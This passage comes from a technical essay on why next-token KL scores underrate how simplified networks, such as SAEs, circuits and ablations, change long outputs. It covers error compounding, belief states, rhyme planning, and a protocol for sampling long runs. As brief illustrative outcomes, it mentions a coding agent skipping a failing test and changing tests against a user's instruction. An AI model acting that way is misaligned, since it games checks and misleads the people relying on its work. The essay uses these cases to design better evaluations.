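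In the second case, small differences add up over many choices, none of which is important on its own. An agent chooses 10,000 times between a free tool and a paid one. The original network picks the paid tool with probability 0.50 each time and the simplified network with probability 0.51, a KL divergence of 0.0002 nats per choice. The agent runs out of money if it uses the paid tool more than 5,100 times. The original averages 5,000 uses, with a standard deviation of 50, so it runs out in about 2% of its runs. The simplified network averages 5,100 uses and runs out in about 50%.

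The total KL here is 2 nats, exactly where Pinsker's bound stops being informative. Canonne uses the same arithmetic to show that telling a fair coin from one with a small bias ε takes a number of tosses proportional to 1/ε², so a bias of 0.01 takes on the order of 10,000 tosses to detect. A shift too small to detect in a few hundred tokens can therefore decide the result of a long run.

If the simplified network instead picks the paid tool with probability 0.51 at half of the choices and 0.49 at the other half, every choice has the same KL as before and the total is still 2 nats. But the average number of uses goes back to 5,000, and the agent runs out of money in about 2% of runs, as it does with the original network. So the per-token score is the same whether errors accumulate or cancel.

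### Why the outcome may barely change

The inequalities are worst-case statements that cover every definable outcome, including contrived ones such as "the text contains an even number of commas". A defender of next-token scores can fairly reply that people care about only a few outcomes, and that most differences between texts don't affect those outcomes.

The data-processing inequality supports this reply, because the KL between outcomes can be far smaller than the KL between texts. Suppose a proof has 100 places where the original writes "so" or "therefore" with equal probability, while the simplified network writes "so" 80% of the time. Each place adds 0.22 nats, for a total of 22 nats. One could nearly always tell from the text which network wrote the proof, but the theorem and the proof's validity would be the same.

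KL can also exaggerate a rare difference. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* that a rare context can dominate the total log loss if the error there repeats at every token. Suppose that one prompt in 10,000 leads to a run of 10,000 tokens with a KL of 1 nat at each, and that the networks agree on all other prompts. The KL over runs is then 1 nat, so Pinsker's inequality allows the probability of an outcome to change by up to 0.71. But it can't change by more than 0.0001, because the networks differ only on that one prompt in 10,000.

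A per-token score of 0.001 nats is compatible with both no change in behavior and a complete reversal. Real simplifications may usually change behavior very little, but testing that requires letting simplified networks write long outputs and checking the results.

### Do errors compound exponentially?

There is an older argument that small errors per token must ruin long outputs. The computer scientist Yann LeCun has made it against language models in general. If every token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

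P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

With e = 0.01 and n = 100, (1 − e)^n is 37%. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports that LeCun's slides include the condition "assuming independence of errors".

A version of the formula holds exactly for simplified networks. If the original and simplified networks' next-token distributions have a total variation distance of d at every position, one can link their random draws so that they pick the same token with probability 1 − d. They then write identical text for n tokens with probability (1 − d)ⁿ, and no way of linking the draws at each step does better. With d = 0.001 and n = 5,000, that probability is only 0.7%. But a run can depart from the original's wording and still reach the same answer. One commenter on *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* similarly objects to LeCun's argument that text can drift away from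 the training data and still be coherent and true.

The dispute is mainly about whether a run can recover from a mistake. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026), a post on a Stanford website, accepts the algebra but questions whether errors are independent and permanent in systems that check their own work. With an error rate of 0.001, a run of 5,000 tokens contains five errors on average and has only a 0.7% chance of containing none. If the model repairs 99% of its errors, 95% of runs end without a lasting one. If a simplification leaves the error rate unchanged but lowers the share of repairs to 90%, that figure drops to 61%. Per-token scores can reflect the loss of repair ability only in contexts that contain an error, which may be a small part of the scored text.

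Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, derives exponential decay by assuming that later tokens never undo an error and that every step has at least a fixed probability of producing a token that exceeds the permitted error by itself. Majumdar allows for paraphrase by measuring distance in meaning, so a synonym adds no error. A checker that corrects the text from time to time slows the decay, and Majumdar expects this to work better for code, where dependencies are mostly local, than for poetry. The supporting measurements cover stretches of only 32 tokens, which is too short to show whether a bad design decision at the start of a program causes trouble thousands of tokens later.

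On the other side, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that most tokens are nearly certain and only a few key ones decide whether the answer is right. With k key tokens among n, they write

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where e_key is the error rate for key tokens and e_non the much lower rate for the rest. If k stops growing at some point and e_non goes to zero, reliability no longer depends on length.

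Splitting the tokens into two groups doesn't achieve this by itself. Twenty key tokens with a 1% error rate give a success rate of 82%, and so does the same expected number of errors spread evenly over 10,000 tokens. The argument works only if the number of key tokens, k, grows more slowly than the total number of tokens, n, which Arbuzov and colleagues offer as a hypothesis. Their most direct evidence is that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend strongly on distant context. But if that share stayed at 9% as outputs got longer, the success rate would still decay exponentially, only more slowly. They describe their model as a synthesis of other people's findings and say that nobody has yet measured all its quantities on one benchmark.

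Experiments suggest that the assumption of a constant error rate is wrong in both directions. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even Qwen3-32B, the best of those tested without intermediate reasoning, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. Sinha and colleagues then inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier turns. The more they inserted, the more often the models got later turns wrong, and larger models were no less prone to this.

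*A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar pattern on repetitive tasks with one correct answer. The share of perfect outputs stayed close to 100% up to a certain length, then fell faster than exponentially.

By contrast, Sinha and colleagues found that models that reason before they answer weren't affected by their earlier mistakes, and GPT-5 carried out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn. The simple formula therefore overestimates how reliably some systems complete long runs and underestimates it for others. A simplified network may handle its mistakes worse than the original if the detail it leaves out includes whatever the original uses to ignore or repair them.

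### Horizon bounds from imitation learning

Researchers in imitation learning have studied this problem for longer. In their setting, a learner copies an expert, such as a human driver, from recordings, much as a simplified network copies the original. These researchers ask how the learner's losses grow with the horizon H, the number of steps in a run.

In the classical analysis, the learner earns up to one point per step over H steps and disagrees with the expert on a small fraction ε of them. After one disagreement, the learner can lose the points from every later step, so the total loss can grow with εH². For example, with ε = 0.001 and H = 1,000, a learner that scores nothing after its first mistake loses about 370 of 1,000 points on average. If the expert could recover from any such mistake while losing only two points, a bound linear in H would be possible, and the loss could be as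 low as about two points.

The linear bound requires comparing the learner with the expert in situations the learner itself reaches, which next-token tests usually don't do. Foster and colleagues describe methods that achieve the bound by letting the learner act and asking the expert what it would have done in those situations. For language models, this would mean sampling runs from the simplified network and comparing its predictions with the original's at each token. These differences add up to the KL in the other direction, and Pinsker's inequality applies to that too.

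Foster and colleagues also show that the dependence on length can disappear. They measure the distance between whole runs by the squared Hellinger distance, which is the sum of (√P − √Q)² over all runs, where P and Q are the probabilities of a run under the expert and the learner. If the expert always takes the same action in the same situation, the learner's expected total payoff falls short of the expert's by at most four times this distance, multiplied by the largest possible payoff. This bound doesn't depend on H, the length of the run. When the expert acts at random, as a language model does when sampled, the main term can instead grow with the square root of the distance. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the learner's shortfall did not grow with H.

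This helps less than it seems to, because it leaves the problem of making the distance between whole runs small. Foster and colleagues show that training on next-token loss does this, given enough data, if the learner can represent the expert exactly. A simplified network usually can't, because simplifying means leaving things out.

Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) analyze this less favorable case in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*. They construct examples in which a good approximation exists, but next-token training picks one whose squared Hellinger distance is larger by a factor that grows in proportion to H, even with more data. Jiang and colleagues give a simple example in which one adjustable number serves both a common context and a rare one. The rare context has a large loss at every token, so training adjusts the number to suit it and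 makes the model much less accurate in the common context. They also present an efficient algorithm that reduces the factor to about √H for a class of simple models with two possible tokens. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient method that stays within the class can do better in general.

These theorems are about worst cases in models much simpler than a transformer. But they show a risk in training a simplified network to minimize average next-token error. Among networks of a given size, the one with the lowest error may not be the one whose runs are most like the original's.

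Reinforcement learning has a related problem because the program that samples a language model's runs and the program that updates its weights compute slightly different probabilities. Li and colleagues bound the resulting error in a standard estimate of how much an update improves the model. If the KL divergence is at most 0.0001 nats in any context and a run is 4,096 tokens long, the classical bound is 1,677, for a reward that can't exceed 1. Their bounds are 8.2, or 4.1 with more information about the differences, which is still several times the maximum reward.

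*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the largest divergence in the bound with an average, which tightens the bound for long responses. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets stricter limits on early tokens, because a change there can affect everything that follows. A simplified network's error budget could also be stricter for early tokens, though position is only a rough guide to importance. In a long calculation, the first hundred tokens may restate the problem, while a single digit near the end determines whether the answer is right.

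## Internal information that matters later but not for the next token

After "The capital of Texas", the next word is almost certainly "is", and a model can predict it without knowing what the capital is. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, point out that a model may still represent "Austin" at the word "Texas". If a researcher deletes that representation, the model probably still continues with "is", so a KL divergence measured only at "Texas" would be close to zero, but the model may never get to "Austin".

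The damage can come late because of how attention works. At every position, each attention layer turns the current activations into a key and a value. A later position compares its query with the earlier keys and takes in the values of the positions that match best. The next-token distribution at a position comes only from the last layer's activations at that position. Information can therefore pass from a middle layer at one position to a much later position without affecting the output at the first position.

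Training encourages this. Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, split the gradient, from which training computes its adjustments to the weights, by position. Leaving out a constant factor, the contribution of position i is

∇ᵢℓᵢ + Σⱼ₍ⱼ﹥ᵢ₎ ∇ᵢℓⱼ

where ℓⱼ is the loss at position j, and ∇ᵢ is its gradient with respect to the weights as the network uses them at position i. The first term improves the prediction at i itself. The second improves the keys and values that later positions read. Monea and colleagues suspected that the two jobs compete, so they gave a transformer two slots per token, one for storing context and one for predicting. In their largest model, with about 1.7 billion weights, the loss fell from 2.458 to 2.390 nats. A control with the same extra computation but no separation reached only 2.410.

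Kim (2026), in *Which State Should Prediction Read?*, used separate weights for storing information and for predicting the next token, and traced what passes between the two parts. Suppose a novel mentions "Captain Ahab". At "Ahab", an attention head in the storing part records that the previous token was "Captain". This record has little bearing on the word that follows "Ahab". But hundreds of tokens later, at another "Captain", a head in the predicting part attends to the position with that record and makes "Ahab" more likely as the next word.

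Kim also disabled the three strongest recording heads in an ordinary transformer. The loss rose by 0.096 nats on the average token, but by 0.300 nats on tokens that complete a word pair first seen more than 64 positions earlier. The heads were off at every position, so these figures don't cleanly separate immediate from delayed effects, but the threefold difference is what one would expect if later positions depend on the records. Gao and colleagues used 64-token contexts, which are too short to contain both occurrences of such a pair.

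### Three situations with the same next token

Nobody has a list of what a perfect reader of English would need to remember. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses artificial text sources with exactly known rules. One of them, the Zero-One-Random process, repeats the pattern 0, 1, R forever, where R is a fresh random bit each time. It has three hidden states. In S₀ it is about to produce a 0, in S₁ a 1, and in S_R a random bit.

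Someone who knows the rule but starts reading at an unknown point can only assign a probability to each hidden state. These probabilities are the reader's belief state, η. When a token x arrives, the reader updates it by

η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of η T⁽ˣ⁾)

where row i and column j of the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ give the probability that the process, when in state i, produces x and moves to state j.

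At the start, each state has probability 1/3. Suppose the first token is 1. S₀ can't produce it. S₁ always produces it and moves to S_R, which gives S_R a weight of 1/3. S_R produces it half the time and moves to S₀, which gives S₀ a weight of 1/6. Dividing by the total weight of 1/2 gives a belief of 1/3 for S₀ and 2/3 for S_R. If a 0 follows, the same calculation gives even odds between S₀ and S₁. A reader who sees "01" instead knows the state for certain, because only S₀ can produce a 0 and then a 1.

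| Text so far | Belief (S₀, S₁, S_R) | Chance that the next token is 0 | Chance that the token after that is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 10 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 01 | 0, 0, 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

Suppose a simplified network merges the three situations, so that after "01" it predicts as if it had read nothing. Its prediction at that position is still perfect, with a KL of zero. The next token is a random bit. After that, the process is certain to produce a 0, but the simplified network gives 0 a probability of 1/3 if the random bit was 0, and 2/3 if it was 1. The KL is 1.10 nats in the first case and 0.41 in the second, for an average of 0.75 nats.

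Computational mechanics, the theory behind this work, has a stricter rule for merging. Two pasts may share a state only if they give the same probabilities for every possible future. The resulting groups of pasts are called causal states. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) gives an equivalent condition for any summary b of the past:

E[ f(future) | b ] = E[ f(future) | whole past ]

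for every bounded function f of the tokens still to come. A next-token test checks this condition only for functions of the first of those tokens.

Information can go unneeded for many tokens before it affects the output. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) gives an example from a version of Connect-4, where players drop disks into columns and may not use a full one. If each column holds 100 disks, all boards with fewer than 10 disks in every column allow the same moves for the next 90 turns. A model that ignores the disks would pass a test of legal moves on any of these boards and fail only once a column fills up.

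The strict rule sets too high a standard for deciding what information is relevant in a real network. The Mess3 process, another source that Shai and colleagues used, has only three hidden states, but its belief states form a fractal with infinitely many points. An exact predictor must keep any two of these points separate if they give different futures. Shai and colleagues expect that a complete belief state for natural language would need more dimensions than a transformer's activations have. If so, the original network must already discard some distinctions, and it would be unreasonable to require a simplified network to keep them. A workable rule would need a limit on error and a choice of which futures matter, as in the definition by Greenspan and colleagues.

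### The Random-Random-XOR experiment

A trained network may or may not keep distinctions like those between the three situations in the table. A recurrent network carries a single state from token to token and can't recover information that state has lost, whereas a transformer can reread the earlier tokens. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that the theory's implications are much less obvious for transformers, which is why they tested one.

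The Random-Random-XOR process (RRXOR) produces two random bits and then a third that is 0 if the two match and 1 if they differ. For a reader who knows where the pattern begins, seeing the first bit doesn't help predict the second. It doesn't help predict the third either until the reader has also seen the second, at which point the two bits together determine the third. Even a test of predictions two tokens ahead would therefore show no benefit from knowing the first bit, unless it also took the token in between into account.

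A reader who has to work out where the pattern begins can pass through 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token probabilities. Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on the process, recorded its activations, and fitted a linear regression to compute the belief state from them. For every pair of belief states, they then measured the distance between the network's representations, between the beliefs themselves, and between the next-token predictions. The distances between representations matched those between beliefs with an R² of 0.95 (1 would be a perfect match), but those between next-token predictions with an R² of only 0.31.

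The 0.95 mainly confirms that the regression fit well, because the representations come from a regression fitted to the beliefs. But the regression could fit well only if the activations distinguish situations with identical next tokens, and the fit improved as training lowered the loss, so the network does seem to have learned these distinctions.

The regression failed on each layer alone, including the last, and succeeded only on the activations of all layers together. This makes sense for RRXOR, since the last layer has to produce only the next-token prediction and can drop everything else. *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) proves that a model can predict every next token correctly even though the activations that enter its output step are not a belief state. The last layer is therefore a poor place for a researcher simplifying a network to look for information with delayed effects,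 and searching the layers one at a time may also miss it.

### Belief states outside toy languages

In RRXOR, the hidden state governs everything the network reads, but ordinary text depends on many hidden variables at once, such as the topic and the speaker's mood. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) reports that *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) showed that a network trained on several hidden processes at once keeps a separate belief about each, in nearly independent directions of its activations. For five variables with three values each, separate beliefs take ten numbers in total, while a joint belief takes 242. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) adds that attention changes the ideal pattern of updating, so researchers shouldn't expect to find the textbook belief state in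 a real transformer.

Jerpelea brought the experiment closer to real language by hiding an artificial variable in ordinary-looking text. Gemma-2-2B wrote 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea nudged its activations in one of eight directions arranged in a ring. About every 20 tokens, the active direction changed to a neighboring one. Jerpelea then trained a new 110-million-weight model on the documents alone. A regression on the new model's activations recovered the ideal belief about the hidden variable with an R² of 0.49. It identified the correct direction 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an ideal reader who knew the full setup.

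Most of that comes from evidence in recent tokens. A control model, trained on text in which the variable jumped to any of the other seven directions with equal probability, reached 0.41 on the same documents. The difference of 0.08 is the best estimate of what the network gained from learning how the variable moves. The new model tracked the variable even though its influence was weak, contributing only about 0.05 to 0.1 nats of evidence per token.

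Levinson (2026) searched for belief states in an existing model, Gemma-2-9B, where nobody knows the hidden variables in advance. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* reports 13 candidate groups of SAE features whose joint activity forms a simplex, the shape that probabilities over a few alternatives make. Five passed the main test, which required the whole group to predict the model's next-token probabilities better than its best single feature did. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary. The test also fits the theory poorly, because a group of features that tracked something needed only later would fail it.

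A more basic worry about all such regressions is that they can read beliefs from untrained networks about as well as from trained ones. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) compared small transformers trained on sources with four hidden states to identical untrained ones. With clear evidence about the hidden state, the error was 0.029 nats for trained networks and 0.032 for untrained ones, and with weaker evidence the two were practically equal. An untrained network's activations still carry the recent tokens in scrambled form, and a regression can compute the belief from those. A regression on just the last four tokens did as well or better.

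X therefore also replaced the activations with their average for a chosen hidden state. This moved the prediction toward what that state would produce, as long as the evidence in the text was reasonably clear. Using the average for the wrong state made the match worse. These results are better evidence that the network uses the information, but X scored the prediction at the same position as the change, so the test would miss any information used only later.

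### Planning a rhyme

Rhyme is an example of information with a delayed effect. The first line of a couplet determines the sound at the end of the second, but has much less influence on the words in between. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, a first line ending in "grab it". The model wrote a second line about hunger that ended "like a starving rabbit".

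"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that when a model wrote a rhyming couplet, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features there made the line end in "habit" instead and changed the words leading up to it. In 25 other poems, injecting features for a chosen word made 70% of the lines end with that word. The same intervention had no effect at other positions. But planned words were found in only about half of the poems investigated, perhaps because the tools missed some.

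In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) turned this example into a test with two conditions. The first, future-token encoding, requires the feature's direction to rank the later token near the top when converted directly into token scores. For the second, precursor influence, the researcher suppresses the feature at an early position and lets the model continue writing. This must change the next token, change at least one token on the way to the target, and remove the target itself. A feature counts as planning only if it meets both conditions.

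By this test, Gemma-2-2B didn't plan its rhyme for "grab it". It ended the line with "habit", but the features for that word had an effect only at the last step. It did sometimes plan on programming problems. In one, it had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which has index 1 in Python. A feature for the later "1" was already active while the model was writing the comma after the list's name. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed that feature, the model closed the bracket instead, and the program failed its tests.

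The second condition is sensible for a definition of planning, since a plan should shape the steps toward its goal, but it would be a bad way to decide which features are relevant. A feature that stores the rhyme sound at the line break and affects only the final word would fail the condition, because the words in between stay the same. The search also starts with the features that best explain the token being written, so it is least likely to find the features that a next-token score misses.

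Hanna and Ameisen distinguish forward planning, in which an internal representation causes a particular token to appear later, from backward planning, in which the representation also causes the model to write a context that suits that token. They studied five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. One task was to continue "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to write "an" because the word after it will be "accountant". Only the largest model got "an" right more than 80% of the time, and the two smallest always wrote "a". Suppressing the features for the planned word made "an" less likely. An ordinary next-token test could detect these features, because the plan affects the next word.

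In the couplets, by contrast, the larger models began the second line with little sign of planning. Near its end, features that mark the approaching end of a line became active and directed attention back to the end of the first line, where features for the rhyme sound had been active. These rhyme features then influenced the last word. When Hanna and Ameisen replaced them with those of another couplet, the larger models ended the second line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% for the normal rhyme without the intervention. The words in between also changed but didn't make the new rhyme any easier to reach, so the models showed forward planning but no strong sign of backward planning. The rhyme information was present from the end of the first line but became decisive only when the model chose the last word of the second.

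### Present at the line break, but unused

Researchers need to know where a model stores rhyme information to decide what to remove. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, looked for it in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. They first trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the rhyming word from the activations at one position. In the largest model of each family, probes did clearly better at the line break than at the first word of the new line, although the rhyme was on average eight tokens away. All three models would count as planning at the line break by the standards of much of the earlier work.

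Then they tested whether the models use this information. They ran each model on two versions of a first line, one ending in "fright" and one in "fear", for example. They copied the activations at one position from the "fear" run into the "fright" run, let the model finish the couplet, and counted how often it rhymed with "fear". This is called activation patching. The table shows the results for four models, with all layers patched at once:

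| Model | Patched at the last word of the line | Patched at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B depended on the rhyme information at the line break. In its early layers, the rhyme depended on the activations at the last word. Around layer 30 the influence moved to the line break, where patching a single layer changed up to 63% of the rhymes. Ma and Rui traced most of this to five attention heads that carry the information from the last word to the line break. Patching only that route changed 57% of the rhymes. The other 13 models took the rhyme directly from the last word. Their line breaks probably held rhyme information only because attention had copied it there along with other information.

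The experiment used five pairs of prompts and one kind of task, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But the difference between Gemma-3-27B and the other models is far too large to be due to sampling chance, and nobody has explained it.

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, found the same split in a setting where the right method is known. They trained tiny transformers on nested brackets such as ([{}]). To close a bracket correctly, a model must find the most recent one that is still open. Probes could read the nesting depth from the activations, but deleting the directions that encode depth didn't reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Blocking attention from the closing position to the matching bracket reduced accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for blocking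 a random connection.

Whether a probe can decode information is therefore a poor guide to whether the network needs it. A simplified network that preserves everything a probe can read will keep a lot of information it doesn't use, such as the rhyme at the line break in Llama-3.1-70B. A probe on a single layer can also miss information that the network needs, as happened with RRXOR.

An intervention that has no effect doesn't prove that the information is irrelevant either. If a network holds the same information in two places, removing either copy may be harmless while removing both does serious harm. The rhyme at the line break could be a spare copy that the model uses only when the one at the last word is damaged. Ruling this out requires removing both copies together, as in the combined ablations of Braun and colleagues. Sharma and colleagues are similarly cautious about their own result.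 Deleting the depth and distance directions from the activations hardly affected the answers, but further interventions suggested that these directions do help to steer attention.

### Scoring an ablation at later positions

These experiments suggest a simple addition to the usual next-token test. Remove the internal part at one position i only, leave it intact everywhere else, and run the network over the rest of the text. With KLⱼ for the divergence from the original network's prediction at position j, report two numbers:

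immediate effect = KLᵢ

delayed effect = KLᵢ₊₁ + KLᵢ₊₂ + … + KL_T

The immediate and delayed effects correspond to the two terms that Monea and colleagues found in the gradient. In the Zero-One-Random example, merging "01" with the starting belief has zero immediate effect but adds 0.75 nats on average at the very next position. The delayed effect should be reported as a sum, or at least alongside its largest term, because an average can hide a single large error.

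One pass over the text gives both numbers for one part at one position. Repeating this for every part at every position would take far too much compute, so a researcher would have to sample positions or start with parts whose immediate effect is small enough that the usual test would discard them. Removing a part at all positions at once, as Kim did, takes less compute, but it can't show whether the part matters at the position where it is active or at later positions.

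The choice of text matters as much as the formula, because a rhyme feature has zero delayed effect on any text that stops before the rhyme. Good test texts include both the place where the network stores the information and the place where it uses it. Examples are complete couplets, names that return after several pages, or a transcript in which the user forbids changes to the tests at the start and the first test fails 5,000 tokens later. When nobody knows what a part is for, one could look for tokens that the original network predicts much worse when it is given only the last 64 positions. Kim found that this restriction increases an ordinary transformer's loss by 0.36 nats on average, so there should be many such tokens.

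When a simplified network is scored on existing text, the text can supply information that the network has lost. In "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant", the word "an" is already there when the network predicts "accountant", whether or not the network would have chosen "an" itself. Hanna and Ameisen suspect that this is one reason ordinary training puts so little pressure on models to plan. Similarly, if the second line of a couplet begins "and hoped that dawn would end the", a network can predict "night" without any information about the first line, although it might never have written the preceding words itself.

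## Letting the simplified network write long outputs

When a simplified network writes the text itself, an existing text can no longer make up for what the network is missing. Machine-learning researchers use the term "exposure bias" for the mismatch between training a model on prewritten text and having it work from its own output. Arbuzov and colleagues trace the formal description of this mismatch to a 2015 paper.

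### How to run the test

The test compares finished runs from the two networks:

1. Choose the prompts and the outcome measures in advance. An outcome measure could be whether the final answer is correct, how long the output is, or whether the agent took a forbidden action.
2. Switch the simplification on before the network reads the prompt, and keep it on until the last token.
3. Sample many runs from both networks with the same prompts, length limit and sampling settings.
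4. Compute the outcome measures for every run and compare them. Count runs that hit the length limit separately, because a network that never finishes has a different problem from one that gives wrong answers.
5. Sample a second set of runs from the original network and compare it with the first, to see how much two sets differ by chance.

The simplified network has to process the prompt as well as write the answer, because the software usually stores the keys and values of earlier tokens instead of recomputing them. If the original network processes the prompt, the simplified one can still use those stored values when it writes the answer. Its output may then reflect information that it would have lost on its own.

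Sampling settings can also hide a difference. Many evaluations use "top-p" sampling at 0.95, which keeps only the most likely tokens that together reach 95%. In the earlier coding agent example, the chance of skipping a failing test rose from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50. If more likely tokens take up the other 98%, neither network will skip the test under top-p sampling, and the difference won't show up. The evaluation should therefore use the settings that the model will have in practice.

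Rare outcomes require many runs. Let p₁ and p₂ be the true rates of an outcome in the original and the simplified network. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none, a researcher needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

runs from each network. Some examples:

| Rate in the original | Rate in the simplified network | Runs per network |
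|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 380 |
| 80% | 79% | 25,600 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 23,500 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 450 |

If each run is 10,000 tokens long, distinguishing a 1% rate from a 2% rate takes 46 million tokens. That is more than 100 times the number of predictions in SAEBench's main loss score, and the networks have to write the tokens in each run one after another.

The formula assumes independent runs. A thousand runs on the same 30 problems allow a precise comparison on those problems, but they are weak evidence about any others. Finding no difference also doesn't prove that there is none. If the simplified agent never skips a test in 300 runs, its true rate of skipping tests could still be 1%, because an agent with that rate has about a 5% chance of skipping none in 300 runs.

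### Rewriting the continuation or rescoring the old one

Changing something partway through a finished run and rescoring the rest of the old text takes less compute than having the model write a new continuation, but it measures how likely the old text remains, not what the model would write after the change. Suppose a model solves a problem in three steps: "3 boxes of 12 pens make 36 pens", "36 − 6 = 30" and "the answer is 30". A researcher changes the first 36 to 35. If the second step stays as it was, the text still contains "= 30", and 30 remains a very likely answer. If the model rewrites everything after the change, it may write "35 − 6 = 29" and answer 29, or it may correct the mistake and still answer 30.

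Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT*, measured both effects. They replaced one step of a model's written reasoning with an irrelevant fact and calculated how much less likely the original answer a became:

s = ln p(a | original reasoning) − ln p(a | changed reasoning)

In the measure called static faithfulness, a reasoning step is changed and all the later steps stay as they were. For the main score, the model writes the later steps again after the change. The static score therefore measures only the step's direct effect on the answer, while the main score also includes effects that pass through later steps.

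With Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, the average score was 0.30 nats when the old steps stayed in place and 0.59 when the model rewrote them. Swaroop and colleagues consider this the typical pattern. If a model works out the answer in its last step, an earlier change hardly matters as long as that step is still there. When they cut the reasoning off before the replaced step, the score rose to 2.54, so the remaining text does contain much of the information about the answer.

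The static score can also be higher than the regenerated score. On SVAMP, a set of short arithmetic word problems, Mistral-7B had a static score of 2.05 and a regenerated score of 1.04. A likely reason is that the model often corrects for the replaced step when it writes new steps, whereas the old steps stay in the text even though they no longer fit. So a static score can underestimate or overestimate the effect on a new run.

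These experiments changed the text rather than the network, but the same choice arises after an ablation. Summing the KL at later positions of a fixed text, as the previous section proposed, gives a static score that is good for finding where a network uses a piece of information. To find out whether the information changes the outcome, the researcher has to let the network write again.

### Simplified networks that have written their own text

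Few interpretability researchers have run such a test. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that nobody had adequately measured how an SAE's errors affect the text a model generates. Twenty months later, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still reports the effect of inserting an SAE as an increase in loss per prediction, which ranges from 0.08 to 0.24 nats for standard SAEs in nine models.

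*Post-Hoc Sparse Coding of Latent Communication Between Vision-Language Model Agents* (2026) comes a little closer. In its setup, one model sends its activations to another, which then writes an answer. Replacing this message with an SAE's reconstruction gave between 57.5% and 59.7% accuracy on GSM8K, compared with 59.1% for the full message. But each figure comes from a single run, and the SAE changed only the message, not the network that wrote the answer.

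Braun and colleagues generated text with their decomposed model under several kinds of ablation and compared it with the original model's text. They judge that the behavior is similar in most cases. Even with ablations that an adversary had optimized for 20 steps, the text was not entirely nonsensical. But they report no rates or other outcome measures, and their model is too small for long reasoning.

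Researchers usually score circuits on a single token. In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) checked whether their circuits also work for complete answers. They had extracted the circuits from Qwen3-8B for ten language and arithmetic tasks, using only the first token of each answer. In one task, the model has to name the first term to calculate in "6 + 2 * 5". The answer is "2 * 5", but they used only the "2" to find the circuit.

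For four of the tasks, they then rescored the same circuits on whole answers with

m = (1/|y|) × Σ ln p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) − (1/|y′|) × Σ ln p(y′ₜ | x, y′₁ … y′ₜ₋₁)

where x is the prompt, y the right answer, and y′ the answer to a paired prompt, such as "6 * 2". For arithmetic with numbers written as words, the results hardly changed. They were also broadly similar for spelling out a formula in words and for the reverse task, although the word-arithmetic circuit did worse on both.

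On the first-term task, however, most of the circuits from language tasks lost faithfulness. A circuit for gendered pronouns had recovered 35% of the model's preference for the right answer by the first-token score, compared with 57% for the task's own circuit. There is no obvious reason a pronoun circuit should help with the order of operations, so the first-token score was probably too high. Kisako and colleagues suggest that a complete expression is a harder test than its first token.

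This is still fixed-text scoring, because the text already contains "2 *" when the network predicts the "5". Letting the circuit write freely would require a different ablation, because the current method overwrites everything outside the circuit with activity from a paired prompt of equal length. Once the network writes its own text, there is no obvious paired text to take that activity from.

The best test so far comes from Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026). In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, they studied what changes inside a model when further training turns it into a reasoning model. They replaced each feed-forward block in the reasoning model with the corresponding block from the model before that training, plus an adapter, which is a small transcoder that supplies the difference. They did this for one pair of models with about 7 billion weights each and another with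 about 32 billion each.

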